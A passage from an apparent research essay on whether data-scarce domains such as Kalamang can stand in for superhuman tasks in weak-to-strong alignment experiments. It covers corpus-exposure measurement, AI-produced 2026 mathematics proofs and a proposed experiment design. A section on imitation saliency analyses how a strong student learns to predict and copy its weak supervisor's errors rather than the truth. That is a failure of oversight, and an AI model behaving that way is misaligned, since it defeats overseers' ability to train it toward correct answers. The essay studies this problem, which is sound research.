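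Agda may remain scarce for longer than Lean did, since fewer people use it. But a model that is good at Lean could produce more Agda without anyone writing it by hand, by translating Lean proofs and keeping the translations that Agda accepts, much as MultiPL-T did with Python.

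## How can residual exposure be measured, and how much is too much?

A domain can make up a tiny share of a corpus and still appear in it a great deal. If 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus is about one domain, the model has been trained on

$$0.00001 \times 10^{13} = 10^{8}, \text{ or 100 million, tokens}$$

on that subject. That is several hundred books the length of the Kalamang grammar, and much less can be enough. The 28.3 million tokens from which Giagnorio and colleagues' model learned some Gleam would be under 0.0003% of such a corpus. (They trained on those tokens in one block after pretraining, which probably had more effect than the same text scattered through the corpus would have had.)

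An experimenter therefore needs to know the absolute amount of text and what it contains. How to find this out depends on whether the corpus is public.

### Searching an open corpus

The simplest method is to search the corpus for known text. Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take too long, so the search engine in *Infini-gram* (2024) indexes the corpus in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and a program can count them in a fraction of a second. The paper's indexes cover 5 trillion tokens.

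*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed this kind of index to 44% of the size of the text and used it to search 46 terabytes of web data for benchmark questions. It split each question into overlapping 50-character strings and called the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. In one widely used pretraining corpus, 40.1% of the SQuAD reading questions checked were dirty, as were 27.7% of those from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For GSM8K mathematics problems, the share was 0.2% in that corpus and 5.5% in a web crawl from early 2025.

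Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the matches by what had leaked. In the same pretraining corpus, 82.6% of the dirty questions came with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% came with no answer. The distinction matters here because a question without its answer exposes the model to the material but doesn't demonstrate how to answer it.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, work in the other direction, from a model's answer back to its training data. Their tool has five steps:

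1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, which are usually long and contain uncommon words.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well they match the prompt and the answer.

The tool takes about 4.5 seconds to search 4.6 trillion tokens for matches to an average answer. An experimenter could run a student's Brainfuck programs through it to check for copying. The tool's developers point out that finding a matching document doesn't prove that it caused the answer.

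Exact search also misses reworded text. Xu and colleagues' search is even case-sensitive. In code, renaming variables is enough to break up the matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that after such renaming, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for passages of more than 15 tokens. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) partly solves this by searching corpora of similar size while allowing for substituted, added and missing words. It still wouldn't connect a Brainfuck program to a Python program that uses the same algorithm.

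Counts from a raw corpus can overstate exposure if the developer removed duplicates before training. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) analyzed ten large corpora and found that about half the documents in one of them, RedPajama, were duplicates.

### Classifying documents

A search for distinctive strings, such as a Kalamang word or a common Brainfuck loop, finds only documents that contain strings the experimenter thought to look for. A classifier can find documents that this search misses. The experimenter collects examples of the domain and of ordinary text, trains a small model to tell them apart, runs it on every document, and has someone check a sample of the results. Blevins and Zettlemoyer used a language classifier to find non-English text in "English" corpora.

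Finding a domain's documents with a classifier is difficult because almost every document in the corpus is about something else. Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 (0.001%) are about the domain. A good classifier might find 90% of those and wrongly flag only 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90,000 relevant documents and about 10 million irrelevant ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be relevant. A second, stricter filter can remove most of the irrelevant ones.

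The 10,000 documents that the classifier missed are a harder problem. They make up about one in a million unflagged documents, so a random sample of unflagged documents would almost certainly contain none of them. The classifier may also miss whole types of document, because a scarce domain has few examples to train it on. A classifier trained on sentences from the Kalamang grammar might not recognise Kalamang in a chat message with improvised spelling.

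### Signs from the model itself

With a closed model, outsiders have to infer exposure from how the model behaves. One approach is to measure the probability the model gives to a text from the domain, since training on a text makes it more probable. But a text that is easy to predict can be probable even if the model never trained on it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on data that included texts they had planted. A standard test based on probability could not detect texts that had appeared only once in training. Much of the material in a scarce domain may appear only a few times.

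In a completion test, which is stricter, the experimenter gives the model the first half of a passage and checks whether it produces the second half word for word. Success on a long, unusual passage is good evidence that the model was trained on it or on a near copy. Failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

A zero-shot score is the easiest evidence of exposure to get, but poor prompting can lower it and transfer can raise it. Accuracy also doesn't always track exposure closely. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars they tested when given five examples in the prompt. On average, each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times in the training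 data. How the model did this is an open question.

If a model's weights are public but its training data isn't, its internal representations can also help estimate how often a term appeared in that data. For some relations, such as countries and their capitals, one linear formula converts the model's representation of the subject (France) into the right answer (Paris). Merullo and colleagues found that such formulas work better for relations that are common in the training data. They used this pattern to estimate how often terms appeared in the training data of a second model, GPT-J. Their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for estimates based on the model's probabilities and accuracy.

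The method can be very inaccurate for rare terms. It estimated that the constellation Boötes had appeared about 975,000 times, when the true figure was 2,817. An overestimate like this could lead an experimenter to reject a good holdout, and an underestimate could lead them to accept a bad one.

### Retraining without the documents

None of these methods shows whether the exposure made any difference. The direct test is to delete the suspect documents, train the model again and compare the two scores. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia questions. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did it for passages that a model could recite:

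1. Pretrain a model on 33.6 billion tokens.
2. Collect every 50-token passage from the start of a training document that the model can complete from its first 25 tokens. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, there were about 150,000.
3. Delete those passages from the training data.
4. Pretrain a new model on what is left, and test it on the same passages.

The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. Each of these that the researchers checked had a near copy still in the data, perhaps with a word or punctuation mark changed. The researchers then deleted any text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage. After that, models could still complete about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

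Deleting a scarce domain's documents but missing near copies would therefore make exposure look harmless while the copies were still having an effect. Even after a thorough deletion, skills would still transfer from other domains. A model retrained without any Brainfuck programs would have learned algorithms from Python, and its Brainfuck score would roughly measure how far those skills transfer. The difference between its score and the original model's would measure what the Brainfuck documents added.

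Retraining is expensive, but experimenters can instead add documents in measured amounts. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) started each experiment from a partly trained model, which cut the total cost by more than half. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run by changing 1.8% of the data, and found no sign that the experiments affected each other. Neither method can show what a closed model's corpus already contains.

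### How many exposures does a model need?

Models usually learn facts gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented people and places into the training of OLMo models. Each time a model was trained on a passage, the facts in it became more probable, then the gain faded as the model trained on other text. To learn a fact, a model therefore needs to be trained on it again before the previous gain is lost. Repeating a passage word for word gave larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains faded faster, and the two ended up about equal.

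*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model has "learned" a fact, and instead measures recall as a function of the number of exposures. The table gives some results of this kind.

| Source | What was measured | Parameters | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) | Accuracy on invented facts | 360 million | Rises fast up to about 300, levels off near 1,000 |
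| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1 extra point on leaked test questions | 1.5 billion | 4 |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 19 extra points on leaked test questions | 1.5 billion | 144 |
| Merullo and colleagues | A reliable linear formula for a relation | 1 billion | About 4,000 |
| Merullo and colleagues | The same | 7 billion | About 1,000 |

These numbers range from 4 to 4,000 because they measure different things. A model needs far fewer exposures to recite the answer to a leaked question than to form a representation that works for a whole relation. Yet the constellation result shows that a model can answer well without such a representation.

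Even for one kind of fact and one model, the share of the corpus doesn't determine how much the model learns. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on a mix that included 1.28 million invented biographies, and it learned almost none of them. When they used only half of the biographies but repeated them more often, so that biographies still took up the same share of the corpus, the model got 37.5% of all the facts right, or about three quarters of those it had been trained on. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy fell back to almost zero. So how much a model learns from 100 million tokens on a domain could depend on how many different facts those tokens cover.

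### Why there is no safe threshold

The harm also depends on what kind of material leaked. The best evidence comes from Kocyigit and colleagues, who planted translation test sentences in the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, as complete pairs, originals alone, or translations alone. Complete pairs raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 BLEU points. Text from one side alone had small and inconsistent effects, and increasing the number of copies from 1 to 100 made little difference. Ten solved examples that are close to the test may therefore matter more than a thousand pages of untranslated text.

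Raw text may still be harmful, and solved examples don't always help. Kocyigit and colleagues repeated the experiment with Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which they had deliberately excluded from the rest of the training data. Even 100 copies of the complete pairs had no measurable effect, and scores stayed below 2 BLEU. The models seem to have needed some familiarity with a language before they could use the leaked answers.

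A model with related knowledge can do a lot with a few examples. In *Massively Multilingual Text Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Zhou (2023) produced useful draft translations into a new language from a few hundred lines of that language. This worked for texts that already existed in many other languages, such as religious texts, and relied on choosing related languages carefully. A few hundred leaked lines could be too many for a language like this, though they would have done nothing for Wolof in the previous experiment.

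The same document can also be harmless for one task and harmful for another. If the task is to translate Kalamang, untranslated Kalamang text doesn't demonstrate the task, and it may even help the experiment by giving the model knowledge that weak labels can elicit. But if the task is to choose the grammatical sentence, every ordinary Kalamang sentence is an example of a correct answer. An experimenter can reasonably set an exposure limit for one task and one model, but a general rule such as "less than 0.001% of the corpus" would be meaningless.

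### When only the student has been exposed

Larger models generally learn more from the same text. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports on five Romanian-first models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose by about 19.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Kocyigit and colleagues found that planted translation pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores 2.5 times as much, on average, as a smaller model's. Chang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, but that further pretraining of the same model did not increase its gain from each exposure.

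Sometimes the smaller model learns nothing from the data. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their training data with worked arithmetic problems. Models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve such problems, but one with 179 million did not. Gu and colleagues saw similar thresholds when they trained models to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

A domain can therefore be held out from the supervisor but not from the student, even if both models had identical training data. Suppose the two halves of each pair in some relation appear together 2,000 times. By Merullo and colleagues' figures, the 7-billion-parameter model would probably represent the relation linearly and the 1-billion-parameter model would not. This is very close to the leakage that Burns and colleagues worried about. (The figures come from only three models, so the exact thresholds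 are uncertain.)

It would be a serious mistake to conclude that a domain is unseen just because tests show that the supervisor knows nothing about it. The conclusion is tempting because such a domain also offers the widest gap between the two models. Size doesn't help equally with every subject, though. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites evidence that larger models improved mainly on questions about popular subjects.

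### Exposure after pretraining

A search of the pretraining corpus can't find what a model learned later. OLMoTrace, unusually, also searches the data from later training stages, which its developers can do because they trained the models. For the largest of these models, the final stage accounts for only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 0.035%. But when the model solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, OLMoTrace found one step of the calculation, word for word, in the final-stage data.

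Late exposure may also raise final scores more than early exposure. In one of Kocyigit and colleagues' tests, planting 100 copies of each pair early in training raised the score by about 70 BLEU points at first, but only about 40 points of that gain remained some 100,000 steps later. The same material planted late had a smaller immediate effect but left the model with a higher score at the end of training. Exposure during fine-tuning may matter even more, since it comes after pretraining.

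Some training data was never on the web, such as a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning or a textbook that a stronger model translated into a language with few readers. Even access to the fine-tuning data might not be enough to measure exposure. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to recite a passage from altered copies whose word-for-word overlaps with it are too short for an ordinary search to detect.

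Using a base model avoids exposure from fine-tuning. But some developers add reworded and machine-written text to pretraining data, so even a complete search of the public web couldn't show that a recent closed model wasn't trained on the task.

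## Does scarcity resemble the novelty of superhuman problems?

Alignment researchers would learn little from even a domain with no residual exposure unless unfamiliar tasks resemble superhuman ones, meaning tasks that no person can do. The two have a lot in common. Suppose one model has to pick the grammatical sentence from two in Kalamang, and another has to decide which of two strategies would settle an open problem in mathematics. Neither model can recall the answer from its pretraining data or has demonstrations to imitate, so both have to rely on indirect knowledge, such as the grammar of other languages or theorems from neighbouring fields.

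One could also argue that the remaining differences don't matter. Pretraining leakage makes the right answer salient, but much less so in a scarce domain. If salience determines how well weak labels work, it doesn't matter why a student lacks it, and an experiment on Kalamang would be about as hard in this respect as a superhuman problem. It would also be much more practical, because someone who knows the right answers can grade the results.

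The argument is convincing about demonstrations, but the outcome of weak-to-strong training also depends on what else the student knows and what kind of mistakes its supervisor makes.

### Missing ingredients or missing competence?

Any fluent speaker of Kalamang can tell which sentence is grammatical. The task is hard for a model because it lacks the words, endings and examples. Nobody yet knows how to solve an open problem in mathematics, though the relevant definitions, techniques and failed attempts may be extensively documented.

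The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 shows how much difference this makes. One example is the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat space, such as a line or plane through the origin, whose points stay inside it when the operator acts. The axis of a rotation in ordinary space is an example. In a complex space of finite dimension greater than one, every operator has such a subspace. The problem was whether this is also true of every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles are still defined.

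Mathematicians had worked on this for decades. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) gives the history. Aronszajn and Smith proved in 1954 that one class of operators always has invariant subspaces, and Lomonosov extended the result to a much larger class in 1973. In the 1980s, Enflo and Read found operators without invariant subspaces, but only in a more general kind of space.

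In December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page proof by Claude that the answer is no for Hilbert spaces too. While working on the problem, Claude had read, on 5 November, a construction from a result OpenAI released in October. That result settled an easier question, about subspaces that stay in place under every operator that commutes with the original one. OpenAI's operator consists of blocks kept apart by projections. Claude instead linked copies of the same block with small perturbations, and had a proof by 14 November.

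Claude could draw on a rich literature and one very recent document that it could not have learned much about in pretraining. That document was crucial and in a sense extremely scarce, but Claude only had to read it once because it already knew the surrounding field.

#### The Navier–Stokes blowup

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, where a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved in 88 hours that it can. The question had been open for roughly 90 years.

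The agents had plenty to build on. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), they relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. So did Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had just used AI to solve several related problems. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains the method in general terms. Write the equation as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the fluid's motion and *f* is the outside force. Start with a smooth solution $u_{lo}$, which needs a force $f_{lo}$, and add a correction $u_{hi}$ that varies over much shorter distances:

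$$N(u_{lo}+u_{hi}) = f_{lo}+f_{hi}$$

The hard part is finding a fairly large correction to the motion that needs only a tiny correction to the force. If this can be repeated at ever shorter distances, the motion blows up while the force stays smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for a simpler equation that describes flow through porous rock. By 2023 they also had a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with a rough force. Buckmaster and Alpöge found a variant that kept the force smooth for Euler, and OpenAI's agents achieved a smooth force for Navier–Stokes.

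The method came from a small niche. Most researchers in the area used computer-assisted proofs, but Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers, and Quanta Magazine describes him and Córdoba as oddballs. This resembles the niche sciences, where the general methods are widely published but the crucial facts appear in only a few papers. However, OpenAI's agents could search a cached copy of the internet, so they didn't need to remember the relevant papers from pretraining.

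They also exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone, more than 4,000 times as much text as the corpus from which Giagnorio and colleagues' model learned some Gleam. This much work can make up for missing demonstrations if the necessary knowledge is available. In a scarce domain, that knowledge is missing too, and reasoning can't supply it. For example, no amount of reasoning would reveal that *sor* means fish.

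#### Were these results typical?

Other results from 2026 fit the same pattern. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes two further proofs from November. The table lists what each result drew on.

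| Result | Existing ingredients | What the AI-assisted work added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros raised from 41.6% to 67.2% | Papers by Aryan, Bombieri, and Baluyot and colleagues | A way to combine them |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method | A force that stays smooth |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with no force | A strategy that experts already expected to work | The numerical solution and the proof that an exact one lies close to it |
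| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Apparently the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry | Not yet clear, because the proof is enormous and written only in Lean |
| Invariant subspace problem | OpenAI's October construction | Links between the blocks |

All five come from well-documented fields, but they are also all successes, and the problems that AI systems failed to solve may be different. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and at least partly solved 372 (roughly 9%). Some of the other 3,600 may have lacked a crucial ingredient, and others may have been too hard. The five results therefore show that a problem can be beyond human ability without being data-scarce, but not how often this happens.

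If many superhuman problems are of this kind, tests on scarce domains will in one respect underestimate how well weak-to-strong training works. A student may fail at Kalamang because it has seen too little of the language, whereas a superhuman system supervised on mathematics would have read the whole field.

#### Finding an answer and judging one

These problems were superhuman in the sense that nobody had found the answers, but people can now follow some of them. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) notes that the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of the construction within days of Claude's paper on invariant subspaces. An expert who can follow a proof can label it correctly, so experts would not be weak supervisors on that task.

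The generalized Riemann hypothesis is closer to the case that worries alignment researchers, because Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof. Lean can still check every step, so human judgement is needed mainly to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Go Check Yourself did this for the invariant subspace problem by restating the theorem independently and running the proof through three checkers. The 2026 results are good evidence about the ingredients of superhuman work but poor evidence about supervising it, because superhuman advice on economic policy, for example, would have no such checker and people would have to judge it themselves.

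### A superhuman ability that depends on plenty of text

Wen and colleagues developed a method that trains a model on labels it generates itself. They tested the method on a task that models do much better than people. The model gets two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and must pick the one the man wrote. The posts come from the Blog Authorship Corpus, a 2006 collection in which bloggers reported their own gender.

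To measure human ability, Wen and colleagues asked five annotators to label 100 test pairs and 48 training pairs. The annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The pretrained model reached 80% whether it was trained on its own labels or on correct ones. With 100 test pairs, the human figure has a standard error of up to about 5 points, so the model's 20-point lead is much too large to be due to chance.

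The task isn't scarce at all. The web contains a vast number of blog posts, many with a name or a mention of a husband or wife that reveals the author's gender. A model learning to predict this text can pick up thousands of slight differences in style that no person would notice or be able to tally. Few people have ever written down their guesses about the gender of anonymous bloggers, so the model probably had very few demonstrations of the task, but it had the answers themselves in abundance. (Some of the test posts may have been in its pretraining data too, since the corpus is old and widely used.)

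This is a strange and not especially useful kind of superhuman ability, but it is one of the few cases where the weak supervisors are real people and the right answers are known. The gap is also large, with the supervisors at 60% and the ceiling at 80%.

Scarcity would have closed that gap. A model trained on only a few hundred blogs would have had no more information than the annotators, and probably less. Similarly, o3-mini's large lead over a weaker model disappeared in Gleam and MoonBit. A student in a scarce domain may have little or none of the large lead that a superhuman student has over its supervisor by definition.

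#### Did human supervision fail?

Wen and colleagues also prompted the model with the annotators' labels for the 48 training pairs. Neither this nor the ordinary training of commercial chat models brought out the model's full ability. These results don't prove that people can't elicit a superhuman skill with weak labels.

The experiment is too small to show that. Suppose the annotators' errors were random and the student already had the right concept. By the earlier calculation, about 225 labels would be enough to identify the concept if 60% of them were correct. At 53.8%, the number rises to

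$$\left(\frac{3\times 0.5}{0.538-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}560,$$

and the model had 48. The annotators' errors probably weren't random, however, since people are likely to share stereotypes about what men and women write about. More labels would then have taught the model the stereotypes as well.

The experiment does show that a superhuman skill can be easy to elicit. Unlike in the sun-poem test, the model found the right concept without outside labels, probably because pretraining had already made the concept behind "which author is male?" salient. How hard a skill is to elicit therefore seems to depend on more than whether people have it.

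### Gaps in knowledge and failures of understanding

Supervisors also make different mistakes in the two cases. When students of Kalamang label a translation wrongly, the cause is usually a gap in their knowledge, such as a forgotten word, and a dictionary or a better speaker would correct the mistake. On a superhuman problem, supervisors may know every published fact and still be wrong because they misunderstand the subject, possibly all in the same way.

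For example, four specialists have given the wrong answer to the invariant subspace problem, which is a yes/no question. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. In 2023, papers by Per Enflo and Charles Neville reached the same conclusion. Enflo knew the subject as well as anyone, since he was one of the two people who had found counterexamples in more general spaces.

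An expert mistake can also discourage people from looking. Quanta Magazine reports that AI found a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible, and suggests that the paper may be one reason nobody had found it before. In the case of Navier–Stokes, according to Scientific American, most experts left the outside force out of the equations because they assumed that any blowup would happen with or without it. They were right that a blowup doesn't need a force, but including one made the problem easier to solve. If they had labeled research strategies as promising or unpromising, they would probably have labeled the first successful one unpromising.

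Such mistakes damage weak-to-strong training more than random ones do. Suppose two supervisors each label 60% of questions correctly. The first makes random errors, so more of its labels make the right concept easier for a student to learn. The second is always right on one kind of question and always wrong on another, which makes up 40% of the total. Its labels follow a consistent rule, so more of them teach the student the supervisor's errors too. A student that learned the rule perfectly would score 60%, the same as its supervisor, for a PGR of 0.

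A superhuman student might also have met the mistake in pretraining, since the 1996 paper and the mistaken proofs are public, along with any work by other mathematicians that relied on them. Much less has been written about a scarce subject, and a student that has read nothing about a topic has learned neither the right answer nor a familiar wrong one.

The contrast isn't perfect, because a small model that hasn't learned Kalamang won't necessarily answer at random. It might choose whichever sentence has a more English-like word order, so its lack of knowledge would produce a systematic error. A few hundred correct examples would probably remove that error. But mathematicians had decades of correct examples of operators with invariant subspaces, and these may have made the wrong answer more plausible.

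### Predicting what the supervisor would say

A student that is good at predicting people can match its labels either by learning the truth, which the labels follow imperfectly, or by learning what the labeler would say. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency and list it alongside pretraining leakage as a way their experiment differs from the real situation. A superhuman model trained largely on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say, including when they are wrong. The students in the experiment were not pretrained to imitate small language models, so they may have been less able to copy their supervisors' errors.

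The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. The actual agreement was often noticeably higher, on all three kinds of task.

A small calculation shows what this costs. Let *w* be the supervisor's accuracy on a yes/no task, and suppose the student repeats a fraction *c* of its correct answers and a fraction *e* of its errors. The student's accuracy is then

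$$wc + (1-w)(1-e)$$

With *w* = 0.6, *c* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.6, the student scores 70% and agrees with its supervisor 78% of the time. If it instead repeated 95% of the supervisor's answers, right or wrong, it would score 59%, slightly below the supervisor's 60%.

Scarcity doesn't prevent this. If an English-speaking labeler who can't read Kalamang has to choose the better of two English translations, they will probably choose the one that sounds more natural. A strong student can predict that choice from its knowledge of English and of people, without knowing any Kalamang. Scarcity removes the student's competing knowledge of which translation is right.

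EleutherAI's Bayesian account, in which a strong prior on the truth lets students beat their supervisors, helps to show how serious this could be. Suppose the labels match the truth 60% of the time and match the student's prediction of the labeler 95% of the time. On average, each label changes the logarithm of the odds, in favour of "copy the labeler", by

$$\big(0.95\ln 0.95+0.05\ln 0.05\big)-\big(0.6\ln 0.6+0.4\ln 0.4\big)\approx 0.47$$

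Each label multiplies the odds against the truth by about 1.6. If the student began with odds of a million to one in favour of the truth, about 30 labels would cancel them. If scarcity reduced those odds to a thousand to one, about 15 would. Fine-tuning a language model isn't exact Bayesian reasoning, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but they suggest that a strong prior on the truth offers little protection once a student can predict its labeler well, and that knowing the labeler matters far more here than knowing the subject.

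A small model's errors are probably harder for a student to predict than a person's, which makes the experiment easier than the real problem. Moving the same two models to a scarce domain would leave most of this advantage in place. The experiment could therefore underestimate both what the student would know in the real problem and how much it would imitate its supervisor's errors, and there is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

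Human expectations can affect a model even without weak labels. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, it tried 650 ideas without success and initially expressed doubt that it could make progress. The employee, who isn't a mathematician, mostly replied with encouragement such as "keep going". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found the improved result on zeta zeros. Anthropic suggests that the doubt may have come from training data about how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, the model had learned to estimate its chances as people would, and the estimate was too low. This is a single anecdote, and the second attempt also used much more computation, so it's hard to know how much the encouragement contributed.

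### Skills that nobody wrote about

The comparison so far covers superhuman problems that people have studied and written about at length. Others could depend on latent skills, which a model gains without human demonstrations. For example, a chess program that learns only by playing against itself may discover a strategy that no annotated game explains. A model trained on decades of earthquake recordings could learn a warning sign that no seismologist has noticed.

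Scarcity is a much better model of these skills. The student has read no demonstrations, judgements or explanations of the warning sign, and there may not be a word for it. A weak supervisor can't refer to it by name, the way Wen and colleagues could with an author's gender. The supervisor's labels would have to pick out a pattern in the student's representations that pretraining is unlikely to have connected to human language.

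Even so, the earthquake model has a huge amount of raw material, which a model facing Kalamang lacks. The earthquake model is missing only the human commentary. The closest match would be a domain with plentiful recordings or measurements and very little written about them, more like Burns and colleagues' image experiment than an undocumented language. PET scans come fairly close when the student has trained on a large set of unlabeled scans. Kalamang would come closer if somebody had recorded thousands of hours of conversation and never transcribed them.

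Reinforcement learning can also make a model's ability less dependent on human text. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained models in Julia and Fortran, and the models improved by learning from their own successful programs, even though people had published relatively little code in either language. A student trained this way gets its initial ability from pretraining on human writing, but human demonstrations only partly explain its skill, and it could be well ahead of its supervisor despite the scarcity.

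Burns and colleagues expect latent skills to be harder to elicit than imitated ones, but they present this as an intuition. The author-gender result gives some reason to doubt it, since the pretraining data probably contained very few examples of people attempting the task, and the model's ability was still easy to elicit. However, the concept had a familiar name, and the pretraining text contained many answers. A strategy discovered through self-play would have no familiar name and no answers in the pretraining text, so the author-gender result on blog posts is little evidence of how well weak labels would work there.

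## How should a weak-to-strong experiment use a scarce domain?

A low PGR on Kalamang could mean that the student's training data had no examples of the task, or only that the student couldn't read the language. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to compare several languages, report more than PGR, and then change the information the student has. The design below does this for one task, and no published study seems to have run it.

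### The same task in four languages

Each test item is a sentence with two English translations, and the model has to pick the right one. For the Kalamang sentence *Bal se sorat na*, the choices might be "The dog ate the fish" and "The dog ate the bread". Both are good English, so style doesn't reveal the answer. The experimenter makes the wrong translation by changing one detail of the right one, which doesn't require a Kalamang speaker.

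The languages could be French, Nepali, Guarani and Kalamang, in order of decreasing exposure. Translators would translate the English side of the Kalamang collection into the other three, so that the content is the same in every language. Kalamang has only about 3,000 translated sentences, which limits the experiment to 1,000 for training the supervisor, 1,000 for the supervisor to label, and 1,000 for the test. The ceiling model would train on the second 1,000 with correct labels.

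The supervisor and student could be a small and a large OLMo model. Their pretraining data is public, so the experimenter can search it to check the order of the languages. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 constructed languages, such as Esperanto and Klingon, by counting how often sample phrases from each appeared in OLMo 2's corpus. Each fine-tuning run should make a single pass through its labels, and the experimenter should repeat it with about five random seeds, as Yao and colleagues did.

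Before any training, the experimenter should check that accuracy falls to 50% when the foreign sentence is deleted and only the two translations remain. Many multiple-choice tests fail checks like this. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtered pretraining data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a biology test with four choices per question. They built a stricter version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

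Even if the same model is the supervisor in every run, its labels will be more accurate in French than in Kalamang, and this alone could lower the Kalamang student's score. An extra set of runs should therefore use a French supervisor trained on fewer examples, to make it about as accurate as the Kalamang one. Flipping French labels at random would also match the accuracy, but random errors are easier for a student to overcome.

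### What would the scores show?

The experimenter should report four scores for each language: zero-shot, supervisor, student and ceiling. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Language and result | Zero-shot | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 78% | 65% | 80% | 85% | 0.75 |
| Kalamang, if the gap nearly closes | 51% | 56% | 59% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Kalamang, if the gap stays wide | 55% | 60% | 62% | 80% | 0.10 |

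If the gap nearly closes, the student knows less. A 4-point gap is too small to measure with 1,000 items, so the student's performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.75 isn't evidence that leakage doesn't matter.

We would expect a result like the last row if leakage inflates the French result. There, the large model can do the task when trained on correct labels, but training on weak labels doesn't bring out that ability. In French, it has read a vast number of translations and scores 78% before any fine-tuning. If PGR instead stayed near 0.75 in all four languages while the gap stayed wide, leakage would probably matter little.

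However, the last row has a second explanation. A large model might learn a good deal of Kalamang from 1,000 correct labels and much less from 1,000 labels if 400 are wrong. The ceiling would then be high because of what the model learned during fine-tuning, and the student would score low because it started out knowing almost nothing. The zero-shot score can't distinguish the two explanations, because it would be near chance under both.

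### Adding knowledge without answers

To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can give the student the missing knowledge while still withholding demonstrations. This takes three copies of the large model:

1. Leave the first copy unchanged.
2. Continue pretraining the second on untranslated Kalamang text, a dictionary and a grammar.
3. Continue pretraining the third on the same material plus translated sentences and discussions of good and bad translations. None of these may come from the test.

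Each copy then trains once on the same weak labels, to make a student, and once on correct labels, to make a ceiling. The supervisor gets none of the new text. The scores below are again invented, and the supervisor scores 60% throughout.

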